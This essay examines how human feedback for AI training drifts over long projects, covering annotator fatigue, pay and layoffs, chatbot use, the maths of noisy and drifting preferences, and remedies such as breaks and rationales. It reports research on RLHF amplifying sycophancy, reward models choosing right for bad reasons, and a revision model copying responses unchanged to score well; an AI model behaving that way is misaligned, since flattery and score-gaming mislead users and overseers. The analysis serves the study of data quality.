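Scientific conferences have run for much longer than AI annotation projects, and complaints about their reviews are common. Kuznetsov and colleagues found no consistent decline in the median quality of reviews. They sampled about 1,000 reviews from each year at three venues: the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, and ARR, a reviewing service for language research. They averaged six measures into one score from 0 to 1. The score rose at ICLR in 2021 and 2025 and at NeurIPS in 2025, but the increases may be too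 small to matter in practice.

The review forms changed over the years, much as annotation guidelines do. ICLR used a single text box until 2021 and later split its form into sections. To make the reviews comparable, Kuznetsov and colleagues had a language model rearrange each one into bullet points and then checked a sample for missing or invented content.

Only ICLR publishes all its reviews. NeurIPS and ARR release mostly reviews of accepted papers, or those whose authors and reviewers consent, and these reviews may be better than average. This would distort the trend only if the selection changed from year to year. At ICLR, reviews of accepted papers scored 0.24 and those of rejected papers 0.23, so acceptance seems to make little difference to the score.

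A bigger problem is that four of the six measures (the number of characters, points, requests and references to the paper) tend to rise with length. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to expand three rough notes into two pages would get a higher score without reading the paper more carefully. Scores from recent years could therefore hide a fall in human effort. However, the overall score correlated reasonably well with human ratings of 100 reviews, at between 0.5 and 0.8.

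Kuznetsov and colleagues also suggest why people might perceive a decline that didn't happen. If the share of bad reviews stays the same while the number of reviews grows, more authors receive a bad one. In annotation, likewise, if 5% of Llama 2's comparisons had been careless in every batch, the number of careless comparisons would have grown from 278 in the first week to about 12,500 in the last. A manager could avoid mistaking that growth for a decline in quality by checking a random sample each week instead of counting complaints.

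For AI projects, the study is mainly a reason not to assume that average quality must fall as a project grows. It is weaker evidence about paid annotators, because a reviewer writes a few long reports a year for a named editor, while an annotator may write dozens of short critiques in a day.

### What Pareto says about fatigue

Pareto AI's *Annotation fatigue*, an undated guide from a company that supplies annotators, says that quality declines over long projects as annotators tire. It says tired people make more mistakes, work more slowly and are more likely to leave. Vendors can see how long people work and when they quit, which outsiders can't, but the guide gives no error rates, times or departure figures. It also says that engagement "directly correlates" with lasting data quality, but doesn't report a correlation. The company makes these claims while explaining why its workforce is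 better looked after than others, so they are closer to marketing than to evidence.

Microsoft's web page judges got faster during long sessions, and the students who labelled Setswana tweets got faster over ten weeks. A vendor that looked only for slow workers would miss people who were working quickly because they had stopped reading.

The annotators Pareto quotes find different kinds of work taxing. One says that choosing between two responses is more stressful than tasks with a right answer, because it involves rereading and second-guessing. Another finds simple, repetitive tasks the most draining. A third prefers high-volume work that varies slightly to tasks that need intense focus for half an hour. The company chose these few people, but their accounts show why fatigue may be hard to predict from a task's difficulty.

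Another annotator describes how the tasks change over a project: "The remaining cases are harder because they are less familiar." If annotators can skip tasks, they do the easy ones first and leave the hard ones for the end. Late critiques would then take longer to write and contain more doubt, even if the annotators weren't tired. A project could check for this by recording skips, or avoid it by assigning tasks at random.

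### Pay, pauses and layoffs

Journalists and unions have described working conditions that could affect feedback, but their reporting doesn't measure the feedback. Projects often stop without warning. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former journalist it calls Katya, who got work through Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. Her first project, on which several hundred people wrote model answers and criteria for judging them, paused two days after she started and never resumed.

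Mercor offered one worker a job rating chatbot conversations, with training 45 minutes later on a Sunday evening. Because her previous job had disappeared, she kept working until she had to sleep. Such insecurity could make sessions longer at the start of a project. A researcher who sees poor critiques in the first week might then blame the annotators' inexperience rather than their exhaustion.

Longer projects have pauses too. Business Insider reported in 2025 that a Mercor project for Meta, on which contractors ranked responses from different models, ran for months but often stopped and restarted. The GRE essay scorers were less accurate after more days away, and annotators might be too. Some annotators may also have found other work by the time a project restarts, so the project's average accuracy could change because individual annotators became less accurate or because some of them left.

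According to Business Insider, Mercor said in 2025 that it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day. That is about $50 each a day, so many must work only a few hours or on only some days. Annotators with other jobs may already be tired when they start. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists full-time employees who do this work in their off-hours among the people who train AI. If one of them logs in at eight in the evening, the first hour in the project's records might be the tenth hour of their working day.

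Pay also affects how much effort is worth making. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinationals, notes that many platform workers are paid for a task only if the client approves it. This rule rewards what the checker can see, which may be a critique's length and form rather than its accuracy. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems of American data workers. Time pressure would tend to shorten critiques, and unclear metrics would encourage workers to copy whatever passed last time.

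According to SOMO, staff at the Dublin offices of Covalen, whose work for Meta includes AI training, went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition, better wages, and better leave and redundancy terms. A strike could change who writes the feedback for a few weeks and could cause a dip or jump in the data unrelated to drift.

Layoffs and changes in hiring last longer. Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter, reports that Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 contractors in July 2025, then moved many of them to Outlier, its platform for gig workers. In October, the company closed a team of generalist contractors in Dallas as it turned to technical and expert work. The newsletter also cites an investigation that found falling pay on Outlier. If skilled annotators leave because of lower pay, a project's critiques could get worse. Replacing generalists with engineers and doctors could make critiques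 more specific overall, which would also hide any decline among annotators who stay but lose interest.

To measure the effect of a pay cut, a vendor could compare the same annotators' work on similar tasks before and after the cut. The vendor would also need a comparison group whose pay didn't change, in case a new model or guideline arrived in the same week. It could create that group by cutting pay in one country a month before another.

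### Annotators who use chatbots

Annotators can use cheap chatbots to produce fluent text with almost no effort, and clients have begun to check for this. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) relays reports that contractors who helped train ChatGPT lost their jobs for using AI tools. It says internal documents show that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for AI use. The number of dismissals would be a poor measure of how many people use chatbots, because audits miss careful users and may wrongly flag people who simply write formally.

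Chatbot use can make a project's feedback look better. Suppose 100 annotators each name two real faults per critique, and then 30 of them start pasting in chatbot critiques that name three real faults and one invented one. The average number of faults named per critique rises from 2 to 2.6, but 0.3 of those are invented. A count of faults or references would show an improvement, and only someone who checked the critiques against the responses would notice the invented faults.

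Agreement can also rise as more annotators start using the same chatbot. Suppose two annotators usually reach the same verdict 70% of the time, but 95% of the time if both use the chatbot. If 30% of annotators use it, only 9% of pairs consist of two users, so overall agreement is 72%. If 80% use it, agreement reaches 86%. A manager could attribute this increase to better training, even though most of the judgments no longer come from people.

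Timing can help separate chatbot use from fatigue. Tired annotators should improve after a break, whereas pasted critiques should be as long and fluent late at night as in the morning. When a developer updates a chatbot, all the annotators who rely on it may change style in the same week. A new guideline could cause an equally sudden change, but it should also affect annotators who write their own critiques.

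## What happens to models trained on such feedback

No published study seems to have trained one model on annotators' early feedback and another on the same people's late feedback. Lin and colleagues came closest when they trained a model to write code review comments, using reviewers' past experience as a signal of how good each comment in the training data was. But experienced and inexperienced reviewers are different people who often look at different code, so the study couldn't show what happens when one person's feedback changes. The next best approach is to examine separately how comparisons, ratings and critiques affect training. Much of the effect of comparisons and ratings can be worked out mathematically, and several teams have tested what models do with poor critiques.

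### Random mistakes in comparisons

Suppose careful readers prefer response A to response B with probability p, and annotators record the wrong choice in a share e of cases, at random. A can then win in two ways: an annotator prefers A and records it correctly, or prefers B and records A by mistake. The recorded rate is

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e$$

If p is 0.80 and e is 0.15, A wins 71% of the recorded comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that people pick A. The reward model should learn a gap of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, but it learns ln(0.71/0.29) = 0.90.

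Guesses are right half the time, so an error rate of 15% means guessing on 30% of comparisons. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models annotators this way, as people who either judge a comparison carefully or answer at random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) also considers annotators whose carelessness shrinks every score gap in the same proportion. The two assumptions give similar results for close comparisons but not for easy ones:

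| Careful readers who prefer A | Recorded, if 30% of picks are guesses | Recorded, if every gap shrinks by 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 57% |
| 80% | 71% | 71% |
| 95% | 82% | 87% |
| 99% | 84% | 95% |

Annotators who click without reading will make mistakes even on easy comparisons, while those who skim will still notice obvious problems, such as a response in the wrong language. A project could therefore use mistakes on easy pairs to tell whether its tired annotators are skimming or not reading at all.

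Random mistakes mostly slow learning down. As long as annotators are wrong less than half the time, the better response keeps the higher score, and more data can make up for the mistakes. At an error rate of 15%, a close comparison needs about twice as many labels (1/0.7²) as it would without errors to identify the better response with the same confidence.

Smaller gaps also weaken the chat model's training. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chat model close to its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for the ideal result:

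$$P_{\text{after}}(y) \propto P_{\text{before}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Here r is the reward model's score for response y, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by four, while a gap of 0.90 multiplies them by about 2.5. Developers could lower the penalty to compensate, but this would only roughly correct the problem, because guessing shrinks large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones.

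### A stricter annotator and a newer model

Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so taking a point off every response would leave the chat model unchanged. Ratings become misleading when an annotator grows stricter while the responses are changing too. Suppose Marta rates an old model's responses in September and a new model's in February, by which time she has become a point stricter:

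| | Quality by her September standard | Rating she gives |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, September | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| New model, February | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The new responses are half a point better, but the reward model learns that they are half a point worse. If the new model writes shorter paragraphs, the reward model will give short paragraphs lower scores, and the next chat model will go back to writing long ones.

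If Marta had instead compared pairs of the new model's responses in February, her extra strictness would have cancelled out. Rating old and new responses in random order in both months would also have helped, because neither model would have received more than its share of strict ratings.

### Why drift does more harm than random mistakes

Comparisons don't protect against a change in what annotators like. Imagine a set of comparisons between a long response and a short one that are equally good. At first, annotators pick the long one 50% of the time. Later they pick it only 44% of the time, because they have grown bored with long answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the average preference as

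$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where p₀ is the original rate, f is the share of picks that people made after the change, and δ is the size of the change. If half the picks are late ones, the average is 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.47, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.12 in favour of short answers.

Random mistakes would not have created a preference here, because when p = 0.50 in the earlier formula, p′ is also 0.50 at any error rate. Drift creates a preference between equally good responses, and collecting more of the same data only increases the reward model's confidence in that preference.

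A gap as small as 0.12 would raise the share of short answers from 50% to 53% with λ = 1, and to 77% with λ = 0.1, although even the bored annotators chose the short answer only 56% of the time.

Hiring more annotators doesn't correct for drift if they all drift the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that annotators who share a vendor and working conditions may make similar judgments, so their number exaggerates how much evidence they provide. In their example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much evidence as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its average size.

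These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's main hypothesis, that annotators under sustained strain come to favour emotionally validating responses, is also untested. The most direct test would need records of each annotator's work, which only companies have.

There is better evidence for the amplification. Shapira and colleagues proved when training makes a trait, such as brevity, more common. If a share q of the chat model's responses had the trait before training, the change in that share is

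$$\frac{q(1-q)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(r/λ) for responses with and without the trait, and Z is the average for all responses. The trait spreads if m₁ is larger. It hardly spreads if the model almost never showed it before, because q is then close to zero. When the penalty is weak, a few responses with very high scores can dominate these averages, so a trait can spread even if it lowers the typical score.

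Shapira and colleagues applied this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. In their experiments with several models and datasets, reward gaps that favoured one side were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration. They did not study bias that changes over time. A bias that appeared only halfway through a project should have a smaller effect, since the earlier data would dilute it.

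### Should recent preferences count for more?

Developers could account for drift by giving old comparisons less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does this in a version of direct preference optimization, which trains a chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For example, if a comparison lost 10% of its weight each month, one from six months ago would count about half as much as a new one.

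Giving older preferences less weight makes sense if the model should follow the newest ones, for example because users' tastes have changed or annotators have learned that some medical advice is out of date. But if annotators have become bored or careless, it gives the worst data the most weight. Developers can't tell from the dates alone which has happened.

Discounting old comparisons also wastes useful data when standards haven't changed. In Meta's CharacterFlywheel project, the reward model trained on all the batches did well on both old and new ones, so the old comparisons were probably still useful.

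### Labels from the second half of a session

One experiment comes close to comparing models trained on early and late labels from a single session, although different people supplied the two sets. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a labelling task. These are the hate-speech labels in which Beck and colleagues later looked for order effects. Each version covered the same 3,000 tweets, and the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, separately on the labels from each. They then tested every model on new tweets with labels from all five versions:

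| Version of the task | Tweets labelled hateful | Tweets labelled offensive | Model accuracy, hateful | Model accuracy, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| Hateful, then offensive, for each tweet | 29.6% | 58.8% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Offensive, then hateful, for each tweet | 28.2% | 58.5% | 68.1% | 80.2% |
| Hateful for all 50 tweets, then offensive | 33.5% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
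| Offensive for all 50 tweets, then hateful | 31.8% | 59.0% | 69.6% | 79.4% |

The accuracy figures average the model's success rates on tweets with and without the label. They varied by two to three points between versions of the task, so its design affected the trained models as well as the labels.

The last two rows are relevant to fatigue. In each, annotators answered one question about all their tweets and then went through the same tweets again for the other question. Models trained on first-pass and second-pass labels were almost equally accurate, at 70.1% and 69.6% for hateful tweets and 79.4% and 79.7% for offensive ones. Fatigue therefore did little harm to the models, though a batch was only 50 tweets, much less than a day's annotation. Annotators had also already read the tweets by the second pass, which could have made up for tiredness.

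Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason why models that predicted offensive language did worse when the test labels came from the second pass. But if tired annotators had produced worse test labels, models that predicted hateful tweets should also have done worse, and they didn't.

### Simulated fatigue

In the master's thesis *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) simulated tired annotators in active learning, where people label the examples on which a model's predictions are least certain. The thirty annotators, who were right about 75% of the time on average, supplied 1,224 labels over two simulated days. Once an annotator had labelled 50 examples within two consecutive work periods, their accuracy fell by 2 percentage points, then by another 2 points for every further 20 examples. A second simulation used drops of 4 points.

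One system chose annotators by their past accuracy alone. Another also considered their current mood and fatigue. Averaged over five datasets, the fuller system did better:

| Accuracy lost per fatigue level | Extra correct labels | Gain in model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 36.8% | 2.5% |
| 4 points | 42.3% | 3.7% |

Increasing the number of correct labels by a third made the trained model only slightly more accurate. On an easy task, detecting breast cancer from numerical measurements, the model was over 95% accurate from the start, and better labels made almost no difference. On the hardest task, predicting wine quality, the gains in accuracy were 3.3% and 5.0%.

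The gain in correct labels is probably exaggerated. A system that chooses annotators only by past accuracy will tend to keep choosing the same few people. Someone who labelled every example for two periods would label 408 of them and lose 36 points of accuracy, even at the lower rate. A real project that shared out the work would have less fatigue to avoid. Mortágua also found no measurements of how much accuracy people lose when annotating, and had to assume the amount. Because the simulated annotators had no shared bias, the study can't show what drift would do.

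### Experts whose accuracy drifts

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies models that either answer a question themselves or pass it to a human expert. The paper's system learns how the expert's accuracy changes over a session and passes on fewer cases when that accuracy is low, whereas a standard system treats the expert as equally reliable all day.

The researchers took their accuracy curves from people who had labelled small pictures of animals and vehicles. Nine annotators passed the attention checks, but their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Chance probably contributed to these drops, because the researchers selected people whose accuracy had fallen. Each annotator gave 200 answers, and someone who was steadily 85% accurate would show a drop that large about one time in 40.

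For three of these annotators, allowing for drift raised the combined accuracy of person and model from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7%, and from 93.9% to 94.8%. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, but the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from accounting for the usual pattern of decline, since accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points when the system had no information on whether the annotator's recent answers were right.

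They also simulated a radiologist, using the pattern the Basel team had found in trainees' reports over a working week. The average AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84. However, they had made the drift larger than in the original data to make differences between the methods visible.

In all these tests, the model learned to classify from correct labels, with the drifting expert available only for consultation. The results suggest that a system can work around a tired person's errors, but they don't show what happens to a model that learns from them. The method also requires knowing which past answers were right, and a critique seldom has a single right answer.

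### How a critique model learns stock phrases

Training a model to imitate critiques raises the probability it gives to each word the annotators wrote. Stock phrases are easy to learn because they recur in thousands of critiques, while the words that name a particular fault differ each time.

The model can even become more formulaic than the people it copies. Suppose that "The response is" is followed by "clear" in 40% of critiques, and by each of 60 more informative words in 1%. A model that matched these frequencies exactly would use "clear" 40% of the time. But developers often generate text at a "temperature" T below 1, which raises each probability p to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, "clear" would appear 76% of the time.

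NVIDIA trained a critique model on HelpSteer3. At the sampling temperature NVIDIA used, only about two in ten of the model's critiques contained a criticism that could help improve the response. Many of the others just described the response's quality. Without the same count for the annotators' own critiques, it is unclear whether the model copied this habit from them or exaggerated it.

Wang and colleagues worked around the problem by generating up to 64 critiques per response and choosing those with the most words from a short list: "however", "improve", "lack", "benefit" and "but". Going from two useful critiques to 16 raised the score on Arena Hard, an automatic test with difficult requests, from 87.0 to 89.0, but the margins of error were about 1.5 points, so the gain is uncertain. The word list also selects for criticism rather than specificity. For example, "The response could benefit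 from more detail" contains a listed word but would fit almost any response.

### Human editors who ignored the critiques

To train the model that revises responses, NVIDIA sent the critiques to a separate group of annotators, who edited the responses. It left out responses that most annotators had called perfectly helpful, because they had nothing to fix, and those that most had called not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. It also removed individual critiques that called a response perfect.

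In many early edits, the editors disagreed with the critiques and instead changed what they thought was wrong. When the research team checked a sample of the disagreements, the critics were right much more often than the editors. Wang and colleagues point out that editors had a reason to overlook serious faults, because fixing them would take longer. The faulty edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, whereas edits that followed the critiques lengthened them by 33. Deleting text is easier than writing it, so the editors who made the faulty edits seem to have been satisficing, or doing just enough to get by.

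NVIDIA had the work redone. It also paired the faulty edits with good edits of the same responses and trained a reward model to tell the two apart. Poor work can therefore be useful training data if someone has recognised it as poor.

Critiques that the editors hadn't used were another problem, because they would have trained the revision model to ignore criticism. NVIDIA used a language model to check each critique against the editor's own summary of changes, and dropped critiques that the summary didn't address. This left an average of 2.3 critiques per edit. The filter may favour vague critiques such as "some parts could be more detailed", which almost any addition addresses, over specific ones such as a wrong boiling point, which only one change addresses.

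### Revising with and without critiques

After training on the human edits, the revision model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the critiques described clear faults. Human editors keep most of the original words, so a model that imitates them can do well in training by copying. NVIDIA stopped this with reinforcement learning, using the reward model trained on good and bad edits.

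NVIDIA also trained a revision model on the same edits without showing it the critiques. The comparison gives some idea of how much a critique adds:

| Responses | AlpacaEval (easy requests) | Arena Hard (difficult requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Revised without critiques | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Revised with critiques | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Revised with critiques, after reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 87.0 |

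On easy requests, the model did better without critiques. On difficult ones, revising without critiques was no better than leaving the response alone, but critiques helped a little. Vague critiques should therefore do the most harm on difficult requests, where the revising model is least able to find the fault itself. However, the Arena Hard differences are small compared with the margins of error.

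The whole system produced larger gains for a weaker starting model, raising Llama 3.3 from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard. NVIDIA's best version, which used many drafts and critiques per request and a newer model to choose the final answer, reached 92.7 in March 2025, just above the leading reasoning models it was compared with. In a small human test, people preferred the revised response in 16 cases and the original in 7, and rated the two about the same in 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. Still, the critiques written by thousands of paid annotators were good enough to train a useful system, even though some of the critiques were vague.

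### Tests of vague and irrelevant critiques

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) tested vagueness more directly. Models translated written requirements into a formal language for timing rules, then tried again after feedback. The feedback either identified the mistake, such as a wrong time interval, or said only that the translation was wrong and asked for another attempt. Accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points higher with specific feedback across four models, and the two largest differences were for small models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

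This task has definite mistakes, so a specific correction is unusually valuable. The critiques also affected only the models' next attempts. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) comes closer to testing what vague critiques do in training. It trained models on about 10,000 mathematics examples with specific critiques, generic critiques, or critiques unrelated to the problem.

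Specific critiques beat generic ones by 1.5 points on the MATH-500 test, 5.0 on AMC23 and 4.4 on AIME24, but did no better on an easier test that the models had nearly mastered. The two larger gains amount to only about two of the 40 problems on AMC23 and one of the 30 on AIME24.

Irrelevant critiques did worse than generic ones on AMC23. This suggests that an annotator who pastes in a detailed critique of a different response could do more harm than one who writes "clear and helpful", even though a measure of specificity would score the pasted critique higher.

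The critiques in this experiment came from a model, not from tired people, and model-written critiques have their own faults. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) checked 50 critiques written by GPT-4o and found inaccuracies in about 20%.

As a control, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) shuffles the critiques so that each response gets one written for another response. If a model revises as well with the shuffled critiques as with the right ones, the critiques contain nothing specific to their responses, which is close to the definition of vagueness. This control would also suit human critiques well. Running it separately on Marta's September and February critiques would show whether they had become less useful to a model.

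A good revision doesn't prove that the critique was good, since the model may have found the mistake by itself. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

A failed revision doesn't prove that the critique was bad. In one example from *Seq@K* (2026), the feedback said that the model should have declined an off-topic question. The model still answered it in every revision and changed only which way of earning extra money it recommended. Other revisions did everything the feedback asked but broke something that had been right before. A vendor that judged annotators by whether revisions succeeded would sometimes blame them for the model's failures.

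### When human critiques become the answer key

Newer methods use human critiques to grade the critiques that models write. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba worked with reward models that write a critique before choosing the better of two responses. With only two options, a model can choose correctly for a bad reason. On HelpSteer3 data, this happened 26% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

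Those figures were calculated as if the human critiques were correct. A model that found the main fault could therefore be counted as having a bad reason if the annotator had missed that fault.

The Alibaba team then gave a model extra reward when it chose correctly and its critique made the same main points as the human one. They measured the match with an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

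Precision is the share of the model's points that the human also made, and recall is the share of the human's points that the model made. The model gets the extra reward if F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is above 0.5. Two models trained this way did better than the same models trained only on correct choices.

Vague human critiques could make this reward favour vagueness. Suppose the human wrote only "there are some inaccuracies". A model that writes the same thing has an F1 of 1 and gets the extra reward. Another model names three real faults, only one of which is an inaccuracy. Its recall is 1 but its precision is a third, so its F1 is exactly 0.5 and it gets nothing extra. Nobody has reported testing this, but from this arithmetic, training on such critiques would probably make models vaguer.

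The effect of vague critiques could also spread to comparisons that have no critique. Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained another model to predict the extra reward for comparisons without one. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human critiques into general criteria and applies them to data that records only which response won. In both cases, a small set of critiques influences training on a much larger set of comparisons.

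### Cleaning up code review comments

Researchers who train models to write code review comments have tried removing or rewriting vague ones. An early example is *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation* (2022), which removed 28,581 comments that recommended no change, such as "looks good to me".

*Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) used a language model to rewrite code review comments. The share that told the programmer what to do rose from 63% to 90%. A model trained on the rewritten comments also scored higher than one trained on the originals on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a generated comment shares with a reference comment. But the rewritten comments are probably more uniform, which makes them easier to predict. If each model was scored against comments from its own version of the data, the higher BLEU score could reflect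 that uniformity rather than more useful advice.

Some clearly written feedback makes a poor training example because it depends on information the model doesn't have. Centellas-Claros (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, found comments in a widely used dataset that a model could not have learned to write from the code it was shown, and language models had trouble detecting them. For example, "this repeats the bug we fixed last week" is clear to a colleague but not to a model that sees only today's change. AI projects can have the same problem when annotators look up facts online. If Marta checks a museum's website and writes that a date is wrong, the model sees her verdict but not the web page, and may learn to call dates wrong without checking them.

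## What prevents or corrects the decline

Most remedies aim to change how people write comments, because rewriting a vague comment afterward can't recover a fault that its writer never named. The right remedy depends on the cause. Rest may help a tired annotator, but not one who has learned that comments like "clear and helpful" are enough to get paid.

### Breaks against fatigue

Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) tested short breaks on Mechanical Turk in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*. Each worker had at least an hour's worth of one task: rating Wikipedia articles, merging database entries, or answering simple questions about images. Some occasionally saw a comic, some could bet part of their earnings in a fair game, and the rest had no breaks. Each combination of task and break had 30 workers.

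The outcome was how much work people did before they left. Compared with workers who had no breaks, the regression results imply these amounts:

| Task | With comics | With the game |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 4.6 times as much | 3.0 times |
| Merging database entries | 2.8 times | 1.3 times (may be chance) |
| Identifying images | 1.5 times (may be chance) | 0.5 times |

Breaks had no significant effect on accuracy or speed. They may keep people working without making them less tired, and Hata and colleagues warn that retaining crowd workers brings more work rather than better work. If a comic keeps a tired annotator working for another hour, it could even lower a project's average quality. But people who did three times as much work without becoming less accurate may have been fresher than they would have been without the breaks. Comparing accuracy after the same number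 of tasks would have helped to show whether they were.

The same team published a further study, *And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015). According to *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, a reader's notes on the paper, workers could play a dice game or read an instalment of a story about every ten minutes. Retention on the Wikipedia task rose by about 20% with either diversion, and accuracy again didn't change. In an experiment with 680 people, de Groot and Gadiraju (2024) found that customizable avatars that evolved as people worked could also increase retention.

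None of these workers wrote critiques, so the radiology trainees whose reports improved after lunch are better evidence for breaks in annotation. A five-minute paid break every hour uses 8% of working time. To make up for the lost time, it would have to make the other 55 minutes about 9% more productive, and nobody has measured whether it does.

### Checklists and quick feedback

Some annotators write vaguely because they don't know what a good critique contains, or because nobody seems to be reading. Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 to review six products they owned. One group got no feedback. Another checked each review against a list of features, such as whether it compared the product with others. For a third group, an expert checked each review against the same list and added comments while the worker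 wrote the next one.

| | No feedback | Self-assessment | Expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's rating, from 1 to 9 | 5.69 | 6.35 | 6.01 |
| Change in rating per review | −0.03 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Workers who left before finishing | 47% | 78% | 61% |
| Reviews that workers revised | Not allowed | 25% | 57% |

The ratings are for what people wrote before any revision. Some of the difference may come from weak writers leaving when they realised they would have to assess their own work. After the researchers also excluded plagiarists and people whose work the expert hadn't assessed in time, only 20 of the 67 people who started in the self-assessment group remained in the analysis. But departures can't easily explain why the same people's ratings rose from one review to the next, so self-assessment probably taught them something.

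It may not have taught them to be more specific. The number of features listed in each review, which reflects specificity better than an overall rating does, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The expert spent about 60 hours giving feedback on roughly 880 reviews, or about four minutes each, and workers took six minutes to write one. Expert feedback on every review would therefore add about two-thirds to the labour. Self-assessment needs no expert, but a project can't use it to measure quality, because workers rated their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did.

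### Asking for evidence

A project can also require annotators to show the basis for their judgments. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, had workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Workers gave only a label in one version of the task, and in another they also pasted in two or three supporting sentences from the page. Five people judged each of 700 pages in each version.

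Agreement on whether a page was relevant rose from a κ of 0.61 to 0.79, even though the researchers didn't use the excerpts to calculate it. Workers who had done at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. Both versions of the task paid five cents, so careless workers may have avoided the one that looked harder, which would also raise agreement.

κ reached 0.85 when four people reviewed a first worker's label and excerpt. That figure is less impressive than it looks, since all four had seen the same answer and might have agreed with it even if it was wrong.

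Kutlu and colleagues asked annotators for excerpts because software can check that the words appear on the page. They avoided free-form explanations because many are hard to check and don't explain the label. An AI project could combine the two by requiring a quotation from the response next to each criticism, so that Marta could no longer write "some parts are unclear" without quoting one.

However, a quotation only shows where the problem is. The comment "'Ethanol boils at 87 °C': this could be better" quotes the response but doesn't say what is wrong. Annotators also can't quote something that a response left out, so the form would need a separate option for omissions.

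### Training over months and years

A neurology department at the University of Rochester spent four years trying to improve doctors' comments on medical students. Mooney and colleagues describe a programme with four parts:

- an annual talk on writing good comments, which also reported on the quality of the department's own
- a shorter form with no numerical scores, which asked for specific examples
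- a year or two on the grading committee for doctors who wrote many evaluations
- an annual award for the best evaluators

The average quality score rose from 6.4 in 2016–17 to 7.6 in 2020–21, above the suggested minimum of 7. Specificity rose from 1.8 to 2.2 and usefulness from 2.0 to 2.4.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because five people graded the early comments and four others graded the later ones. Mooney and colleagues adjusted for differences between graders, but nobody graded both sets, so no adjustment can separate more lenient grading from better comments. Only 17 of the 91 doctors wrote comments in both samples, so changes in staff may also have contributed to the improvement.

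The study can't show which part of the programme worked. Mooney and colleagues cite a workshop for pharmacy supervisors that brought no improvement, and a controlled study in which six months of feedback on doctors' evaluations produced a modest improvement. The paper gives no total cost for the programme, but talks and awards cost little, and committee work takes up doctors' time.

The mentoring trial at Callaham's journal was a stronger test because Houry and colleagues assigned new reviewers to mentoring at random. Each mentored reviewer was supposed to discuss their first three manuscripts with a highly rated senior reviewer who was reviewing the same paper. The 24 mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 out of 5, and the 22 unmentored reviewers averaged 3.4. Mentored reviewers contacted their mentors only 2.6 times on average over the three reviews.

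The estimated benefit was 0.1 points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.6. Editors at the journal cared about differences of half a point, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful improvement. But written feedback and workshops had already failed there, and at another journal the small benefit of a self-teaching package disappeared within six months.

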